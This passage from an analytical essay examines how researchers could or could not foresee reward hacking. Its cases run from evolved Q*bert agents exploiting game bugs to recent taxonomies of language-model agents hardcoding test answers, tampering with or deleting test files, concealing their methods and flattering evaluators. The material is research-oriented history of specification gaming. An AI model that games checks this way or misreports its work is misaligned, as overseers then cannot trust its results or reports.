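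new network = old network + *w*₁ × (changes in the best copy) + … + *w*₅₀ × (changes in the 50th copy)

The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that wins its round by a million points has no more influence than one that wins by ten. The best copy gets 8.2% of the total weight, the tenth gets 3.4% and the fiftieth gets 0.02%.

Atari games are a common benchmark for such methods. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a software platform for them and proposed that researchers tune a method on a few games, then test it, ideally only once, on games they had not used before. The aim was general competence rather than skill at any one game. The agent sees the screen and receives the game's points as reward. As with CoastRunners, the scoring came with a finished commercial game.

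OpenAI reported in 2017 that a more elaborate evolution strategy could compete with reinforcement learning on these games. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a very simple one would do as well. They trained three networks on each of eight games, using 400 processors for ten hours per network. Each trained network then played 30 test games, which began with a random wait of up to 30 steps. Their method did significantly better than OpenAI's in 9 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7.

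Two choices by Chrabaszcz and colleagues left more room for exploits. They let a game continue after the agent lost a life, to allow strategies that span several lives. They also used the full score, whereas reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip large rewards. If a cube earned 25 points and an enemy 500, clipping both to 1 would make them equally attractive. They observed that their agents, trained without clipping, concentrated on whatever earned the most points, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In the game Alien, for example, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the spot where new enemies appeared and eliminated them for points.

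### Luring Coily off the pyramid

In one of the Q\*bert exploits, the agent gathered some points and then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy, Coily, was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed, and the agent earned points for killing it. The agent did this over and over.

Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, and they call this a known bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had thought that the agent lost a life each time and earned enough points to win it back, which would be a clever use of the normal rules.

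Players' accounts support the second version. Atari Compendium, a collectors' site, reports that a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, does not lose a life. The player can score more than 100,000 this way without leaving the first pyramid. The site lists the agent's version as a separate bug because the agent jumped off to the left. So players knew the trick, though perhaps not that it worked on the left.

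The Freiburg paper does not say how many training runs produced this behaviour.

### The level that did not end

In the other exploit, the agent finished the first level and kept hopping, apparently at random. The game should have moved on to the second level, but the cubes began to blink and the score rose rapidly until the game reached the researchers' time limit of 25,000 decisions, about 28 minutes of play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why this happened.

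They report these average scores for Q\*bert after the full training time, with each method's three runs in order:

| Training run | Freiburg's method | OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

Only the best of the three training runs can have included the blinking cubes, because the other two averages are far too low. Even that run's network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 test games. The average and spread of the 30 scores imply that those eight games scored a little under a million points each and the other 22 a few thousand. According to Lehman and colleagues, the best previous score by a learning system was around 24,000. The game's counter returns to zero after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times in each successful game.

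The average of 263,242 therefore describes the agent's play poorly. It is 20 times the 12,775 that OpenAI's best run scored in every test game, but the Freiburg agent probably scored less than 12,775 in most of its games.

### From the emulator to a real console

Some members of AtariAge, a forum for Atari players, suspected that the emulator the researchers had used was causing the bug. One member tried to move after completing a level and could not. About a month later, in a thread started by mckafka99 (2018), a member called gsampson35 reported doing so on a real console. The method was to copy the agent's moves, pause for a split second when the level ended, and then jump. According to Atari Compendium, without the pause a red Coily appears and the next round begins normally. This sensitivity to timing may explain why the agent succeeded in so few of its test games, since the random wait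 at the start would have shifted its moves.

In July 2020 another member, ChildOfCv, proposed a cause in a thread started by LS650 (2018). At the end of a level, the game runs a bonus timer and moves on when it reaches zero. In memory, the timer comes directly after a list of horizontal positions that the game uses to draw falling objects. A different bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. In the agent's game, the level ended with Q\*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above, so a double move could have put Coily in a row that does not exist. The game would then keep writing Coily's position past the end of the list and into the timer, so the timer would never reach zero.

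ChildOfCv called this "just a theory" and had not tested it. It would explain why the level never ends, and also the points if the game keeps awarding the bonus while the timer runs.

### Who knew about it

Two AtariAge members remembered encountering this bug, although Lehman and colleagues call it previously unknown and BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports that no human player is believed to have found it. One member had seen the blinking mode once on a real console without knowing how it started. The other, FujiSkunk, had triggered it often enough to be sure it was a bug, but always died before being able to exploit it and never noticed the extra points.

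Both wrote after the news had come out, so hindsight may have shaped their memories. But weeks before gsampson35 reported success, FujiSkunk also suggested that the bug depends on moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus while Coily is on the board. The suggestion fits both the console trick and ChildOfCv's theory. So some players had probably encountered the bug without learning how to trigger it or what it was worth.

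Lehman and colleagues find it surprising that even the original developers did not know of the bug, though they acknowledge that those developers made a different version. Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade game, wrote on Twitter that the agent's game "certainly doesn't look right" and that the arcade version would probably not behave this way. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reports that Davis also said he could not say much about any port, a version rewritten for another machine. His reaction confirms that the blinking was not part of the game's design, but he had no reason to know about errors in the Atari 2600 version.

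### What someone could have predicted

By 2018 it was easy to predict that an agent trained on the score would use a bug if it found one. Murphy's Nintendo player had done so in 2013, and Amodei and colleagues had mentioned agents that won video games through glitches. Evolved players of other Atari games had also found loops that scored without limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say whether they expected this. Researchers who expect such exploits can at least check for them. In *EC surprising us again* (University of Tsukuba, 2026), a researcher who knew that a student's problem was tricky asked for a video of the best robot and saw it flying away because of a bug in the physics simulator.

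It was also reasonable to expect that Q\*bert contained a bug nobody had written about. Atari Compendium lists eight bugs besides the two from Freiburg. Predicting an unknown bug worth a lot of points would have been bolder, because seven of those eight affect only the picture or the sound.

To predict the bug itself, someone would have had to think of finishing a level in the bottom row with Coily just above, pausing, and then moving at a time when the player normally has nothing to do. A programmer who read the game's code closely might have noticed that a position could overwrite the timer, but ChildOfCv looked for this only after seeing what the agent did. The search could find the bug without such insight. A thousand rounds of training amount to about 800,000 games, and the network chose a move every few frames, even during the bonus, when many people would let go of the joystick.

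### Five in a row on an endless board

A win in a 1997 student tournament depended on bugs in the other players' programs. The final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin was a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Miikkulainen, one entry instead used an evolved neural network.

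The network took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of distances, so a modest change inside the network could move its choice from a nearby square to an extremely distant one. Evolution produced networks that won many games by immediately playing a very distant square. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

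Suppose an opponent stores a square board with one byte for each position:

| Value inside the unit | Distance of the move | Memory for the enlarged board |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10 squares | 100 bytes |
| 4.6 | 100 squares | 10 kilobytes |
| 6.9 | 1,000 squares | 1 megabyte |
| 9.2 | 10,000 squares | 100 megabytes |

The last board would have been too big for the memory of most personal computers in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed a few bytes for the same move.

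Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", but every square exists on an infinite board, so the moves were presumably legal. Against an opponent that did not crash, the network would have wasted a turn, because a piece ten thousand squares away does nothing to build or block a row. The Q\*bert bug, by contrast, was in the game itself and worked for a human player with the original cartridge.

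Neither the designer of the network nor the other students seem to have planned for this. The designer included exponential units to allow a broad range of moves, and the students who enlarged their boards on demand had thought about distant squares but not about how distant they could be. Security specialists already knew that an attacker can crash a program by exhausting its memory. Here no deliberate attack was needed, because a network that produced large numbers by chance would win and leave more descendants.

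### Success, failure or discovery

Chrabaszcz and colleagues count the Q\*bert exploits as successes. They list as a contribution their method's ability to exploit a game's design and even find bugs that bring "unprecedented high scores", and they do not report changing the game or the reward afterwards. They also treat the blinking cubes as a discovery, calling both exploits "particularly interesting solutions". MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* (2018) described the same results as cheating. Lehman and colleagues classify the exploits as unintended debugging.

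The result is reasonably called a success if the question is whether a simple evolution strategy can raise a score. It is a less convincing success for the benchmark's larger aim of general competence, because knowing how to stop one cartridge from ending a level doesn't help in any other game.

The tournament entry appears in the same debugging category, but Miikkulainen has since presented it more favourably. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter in the textbook that Miikkulainen (2025) announced with three co-authors, includes it among examples of evolution achieving goals creatively. The network did win the tournament's games, which was its goal. But both accounts date from more than twenty years after the course, and neither reports how well the network played against a program that kept running.

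## What the cases share and how much was foreseen

The table lists the eight cases by date. The bicycle entry also represents the soccer robot, and the hide-and-seek entry the other simulator exploits after Sims.

| Case | Was the class in print? | Had the experimenters stated it? | What was new to them | How they noticed | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures, by 1994 | Not in any source Sims cites | No record before the runs | Falling counted as walking, and twitching drew energy from the arithmetic | No record; probably odd movement among the winners | At least one for each exploit |
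| Bicycle, 1998 | Yes, in a textbook from earlier that year | No | Riding away cost nothing, so every lap earned points | The bicycle circled its starting point | Number unknown |
| Avida, about 2000–2004 | Only for programs that evade other programs | No | Organisms stopped replicating during the test | Replication rates rose | Two; only the second worked |
| GenProg, from 2009 | Yes, by Feldt in 1998 | In part: they expected repairs to break features | An empty list, a crash and missing answer files all earned full marks | Broken programs had perfect scores | At least one for each gap |
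| Tetris, 2013 | Yes, for faulty rewards in general | Yes: Murphy had seen waiting earn credit | One press of START worked as well as endless waiting | The program left the game paused | None |
| CoastRunners, 2016 | Yes | Yes, six months earlier | Targets reappeared as fast as the boat could circle | No record; the score alone would not have shown it | None reported |
| Q\*bert, 2018 | Yes | No record | A bug kept the level from ending | No record; the score reached nearly a million | None |
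| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | Yes, by Sims in 1994 | No record before training | Seekers could ride on boxes they were holding | A fifth strategy followed the expected four | None; the hiders adapted |

In six of the eight cases, someone had already published a description of that class of exploit. In GenProg, Tetris and CoastRunners, the experimenters themselves had described at least part of it, but this did not prevent the exploits.

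How many repairs the researchers made depended more on what they wanted than on how bad the exploit was. Sims, Ofria and the GenProg team needed a working experiment, so they kept repairing theirs, while the Q\*bert and hide-and-seek teams counted the behaviour as a success.

### General warnings from 1960 to 2014

The oldest of the well-known warnings is Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published 34 years before Sims's paper. Wiener began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. As evidence, he cited a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he wrote that its tactics could be "quite unforeseen".

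Wiener then argued that a machine may pursue its stated purpose too literally. A machine that learned to fight from a war game with badly chosen rules might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. The warning closely fits the CoastRunners boat, which won on points and never finished the race. It fits Sims's swimmers less well, because their trouble came from an error in the simulated water, not from the purpose he had given them.

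Wiener worried most about machines that act too fast for anyone to step in. With such machines, he wrote, people should be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He did not explain how to make sure. In the eight experiments, people could stop the program, look at what it had done and start again, so a researcher who had read Wiener could reasonably have thought that his warning did not apply to work such as the simulated bicycle.

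Two warnings from the 1970s concern measures that people use to manage other people. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it to control something. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) discussed programmes meant to improve society. His law, as Washington State University's *campbells law and performance evaluations* (2015) quotes it, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures".

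Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably preceded Goodhart. They say later writers have stretched Goodhart's law so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and they divide it into several kinds of failure. Neither Goodhart nor Campbell was writing about computer search. In their examples, people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it, whereas Sims's creatures had no concept of a score. Lehman and colleagues connect both laws with evolutionary algorithms, but they did so only in 2018, after most of the exploits had happened. Among the experimenters in the table, only Amodei appears to have applied Goodhart's law to learning systems in print before encountering his exploit.

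In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for a superintelligent machine satisfying the letter of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. The first five cases had already happened by then. The bicycle, the soccer robot and Murphy's paused game were also already in print, so anyone training a game-playing agent had examples closer to their own work than a hypothetical superintelligence.

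### How broadly to draw the class

Researchers may have known the class of failure all along and been surprised only by its specific form, depending on how broadly one defines the class. The broadest definition includes every case in which a system exploits a gap between the score and what the designer wants.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show mathematically how little this broadest class excludes. They compare a proxy reward, which is the one used in training, with the true reward. Let *J*₁(π) be the total that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and *J*₂(π) its total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

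*J*₁(π) > *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) < *J*₂(π′)

so that switching from π′ to π improves the score and makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the pair is safe as long as the robot can only follow one of the eight fixed plans for which rooms to clean.

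That safety disappears once the robot may act at random, as this extension of the example shows:

| Plan | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean the attic nine times in ten and always clean the kitchen | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first plan scores higher on the proxy, although the second is nearly twice as good for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value.

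Anyone could therefore have correctly told Sims or Ofria that their score was hackable. The same warning would have been correct for almost every experiment that went well, because a score counts as hackable if it can rise while the true result gets worse, whether or not the search ever makes that happen. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and others, who wrote imperfect rewards for a range of tasks and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In the other four, the imperfect rewards did no visible harm.

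Narrower classes exclude more cases and are more useful to a designer:

| Class | Cases it covers | What a designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The system exploits a gap in the score | All eight, and most successful experiments too | Nothing in particular |
| It collects the same reward repeatedly without making progress | The bicycle, the soccer robot, CoastRunners, the Coily trick in Q\*bert | Add up the reward around a loop |
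| It uses an error in the simulated physics | Sims's swimmers and jumpers, Cheney's soft robots | Check whether moving bodies gain energy from nowhere |
| It uses an error in collision handling | Sims's jumpers, Cheney's soft robots | Knock two blocks together, or drop one on the floor, and look for extra speed |

A warning can reasonably count as foresight if it points to a test the designer could have run. Only two of the eight cases had such a warning. For CoastRunners, the bicycle that rode in circles and the 1999 shaping theorem both gave designers reason to add up the points around a loop. For Tetris, Murphy had already traced the credit for waiting to the frame counters and the music, so he could have paused the game by hand to see whether those values kept rising.

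Researchers in the other six cases had less warning. Sims and Ofria had no close precedent. The textbook's warning about subgoals did not include a test that Randløv and Alstrøm could run, and Feldt's warning about scoring software did not include one for the GenProg team. General warnings about bugs did not show the Q\*bert and hide-and-seek teams where to look. In one of the simulator cases outside the table, Krčah did have a usable warning, because Sims had already published a stricter way to score a jump.

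The claim that only the form of the exploits surprised people is therefore true for the broadest class of exploit, but mostly false for classes narrow enough to act on. The claim can't be tested for very narrow classes, because every exploit has some detail that nobody had written down.

### Hidden facts, overlooked options and failed repairs

Some experimenters did not know a relevant fact about the environment. Nobody at Freiburg knew that a level of Q\*bert could fail to end, and Feldt did not know that his simulator mishandled not-a-number. They could have found these faults only by testing the software or reading its code very closely, not by thinking harder about the score.

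Other researchers had all the facts but overlooked what those facts made possible. Sims knew that his creatures started upright and that tall things fall. The hide-and-seek team had written the rule that let an agent push itself along without touching the ground. Lehman and colleagues describe another case, in which a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box almost anywhere.

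Krakovna and colleagues suggest that even exploits of simulator bugs come from mistaken assumptions, which are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". This is a fair description of the gripper case, since the researchers had disabled the gripper's motor and not considered that something else could open it. It is less helpful for Q\*bert, because it isn't careless to assume that a game moves on to its second level.

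Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) make a similar distinction in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*. They call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have, and perhaps should have. They do not use these terms in a legal sense. By these definitions, the endless level in Q\*bert was an accidental failure and the circling boat was probably a negligent one.

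They admit that such judgements are subjective, as one of their own examples shows. They class as accidental the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became racist within hours of starting to learn from Twitter users. This classification is generous to Microsoft, which chose to let strangers teach the program in public.

In a third group of cases, experimenters had just blocked one exploit when another appeared. When Krčah stopped rewarding tall towers, evolution produced somersaulting poles. After Ofria varied the test inputs, organisms evolved that performed their tasks only some of the time. When the GenProg team limited processor time, some candidate programs slept forever.

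These cases are the best evidence that people can know what kind of exploit to expect and still be surprised by the form it takes. Krčah had watched his creatures exploit a jumping score, so he must have known they would do it again, yet the new results surprised him. Knowing this also helped him very little. A repair usually blocks the exploit that the experimenter has seen, but it also changes which candidates score best, so the search moves on to solutions that did not score well enough before.

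### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, expected strange solutions and set up his experiment to allow them. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands had argued that engineers follow many rules only to keep a circuit simple enough to design on paper. For example, engineers run the parts of a digital circuit from a common clock so that they can ignore what happens while a signal is still changing. Evolution does not need such rules because it tests each candidate and keeps what works.

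They tested the idea in a simulation, evolving a network of fast logic gates to produce a slow, regular square wave. The best network had no clock but ran about a million times slower than its gates. It combined trains of short spikes at slightly different frequencies, which drifted in and out of step. Its output was a train of spikes instead of a square wave.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, then used a real chip with a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer could change. Each candidate circuit used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits described it. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.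 Thompson provided no clock or outside components, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm kept a population of 50 and tested every candidate on the chip for five seconds. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope after about 4,100 generations. Thompson then held cells at constant values, one after another, to find out which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work less well and, in one case, fail badly. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

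In later tests, the circuit was electrically quiet throughout an input pulse, yet its output afterwards depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

Thompson wanted the circuit to tell the tones apart by any physical means, so it was not an exploit. It might have been one for a manufacturer who needed a design that worked on every chip. Thompson saw this problem and planned to test future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

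Thompson had argued in print for letting evolution use the chip's physics freely, so he had clearly foreseen this general kind of result. He still called the circuit "a surprising feat", and he could only guess at what the unconnected cells were doing. His case supports the view that even someone who expects a kind of result can't predict the specific form it will take. It is weaker evidence about failures, because he got the circuit he wanted.

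### What the testimony leaves out

The Lehman collection is made up of surprises that researchers were asked to submit, so it cannot show how often researchers foresee an exploit. Suppose 100 teams each face ten possible exploits, block nine of them in advance and miss the tenth. The teams have foreseen 90% of the exploits, but a collection of their surprises would include the 100 they missed and none of the 900 they blocked.

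Exploits that researchers foresaw or quietly fixed usually appear in papers only as details of the method. For example, Andre and Teller capped the credit for kicking the ball, and Ellefsen's team changed which foods were edible in every generation. In Thompson's experiment, a circuit that only connected input to output earned a positive score, because his measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. The population would have been stuck with these useless circuits, so Thompson adjusted two constants in the fitness function until such a circuit scored zero. He mentions this only to explain the constants, and Lehman and colleagues leave it out when they retell the experiment.

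The accounts also differ in how long after the events they were written. Murphy wrote while his experiments were still going on, whereas the fullest account of Sims's failed runs appeared 24 years after his paper. When details change in retelling, the new version tends to make a better story, as with the bicycle's shrinking circles and Clark's burning boat. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output flickered for a small part of the time, which he called "not surprising".

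The bicycle and Tetris cases have no first-hand report of surprise. Later readers may have assumed that such behaviour would astonish anyone.

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, or even measuring physiological signals while they work. Both methods would help show how common surprise is, but neither would record what the researchers had expected. A more direct test would be to have researchers list, before a run, the exploits they consider likely, and then compare the list with what happens.

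### What experience teaches

There is good evidence that experience improves researchers' intuitions, as Lehman and colleagues report, but does not eliminate surprises.

Experienced researchers learn to be suspicious. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one chosen signal out of several, and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. They assumed that evolution had exploited a fault in the fitness calculation, so they tested the solution on every possible input, and it was right every time. The solution also relied on the order in which the software applied the rules, which the team had not considered.

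Some researchers had also published the general lesson early. Marc Schoenauer and three colleagues published *Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers* in 1999, a decade before GenProg. They had tried to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions, using a standard measure from geology as the fitness function. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that no seismologist would accept.

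Yet researchers who know about such exploits are still surprised by new ones. Jeff Clune had already worked on the food-and-poison experiment and the Lehman collection when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine project removed its markers, and Amodei had just published on reward hacking when he encountered the CoastRunners boat.

These facts are compatible if experience mainly teaches people when to look for problems. Clune's team, for example, found the missing markers themselves. People who know that something may go wrong notice it sooner, but they can't tell in advance which part of a new system will fail.

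Experience with one search method may also be a poor guide to how a stronger one will behave. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can find an intricate way around a slightly faulty objective, while a weaker one would miss it and behave more or less as intended. A reward that has been safe for years can therefore fail when a stronger algorithm is used, even if the reward stays the same.

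### How recent studies sort reward hacks

Researchers now have far more examples, many from language models that write code, use tools or answer questions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 group these examples into largely familiar types. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses six categories and credits all of them to earlier work. Its own contribution is a set of automatic detectors for signs such as sudden jumps in reward and impossible scores.

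*RH-Detect* (2026) groups examples from eleven public datasets into six categories. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) has its own six categories for agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts hacks into four levels by what the model exploits, from surface features of an answer to the tools and tests around the model.

Many of these types have a close match among the older cases:

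| Recent type | Closest older case |
|---|---|
| Passing an automatic check without a real solution (*RH-Detect*) | GenProg's empty list |
| Changing the code or files that do the checking (*RH-Detect*, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*) | GenProg's deleted answer files |
| Getting answers from information that is not part of the task (*Reward Hacking Benchmark*) | Ellefsen's networks, which relied on the alternating order of food and poison |
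| Exploiting the camera's angle (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*) | The robot hand in front of the object |
| Concealing how it got a result (*RH-Detect*) | Ofria's organisms, but only loosely |
| Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear (*RH-Detect*) | None |

The last two rows fit badly because they involve language. A language model can give a false account of what it did, whereas Ofria's organisms only stopped replicating. Sycophancy needs an evaluator with opinions, which neither Sims's simulator nor an Atari game had.

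The borders between types are uncertain too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for programming agents, defines reward hacking as writing the expected test answers into the program or tampering with the tests. Some agents solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for large ones. *EvilGenie* treats this as a grey area because it might be an honest best effort at a problem the agent could not solve. Some agents deleted the test files after passing the tests, which *EvilGenie* classes as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a single run can fall into several categories, so it uses a fixed rule to pick the main one.

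Agreement between these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because *RH-Detect* can only find categories that occur in the eleven datasets, and people built those datasets around hacks they already knew to look for. A new kind of hack might be missing from all of them, much as the exploits that researchers blocked in advance are missing from the Lehman collection.

One study, *HARVE* (2026), did need new categories. It tests reward models, the learned scoring systems used to train language models, partly on legal questions. Its categories include answers that cite invented court cases, add Latin maxims without substance, or reverse the burden of proof. All of these would fit a broad class such as "looks right to the evaluator", which also covers the robot hand of 2017. But only a narrower category for invented cases would prompt a law firm to look up every case an answer cites.
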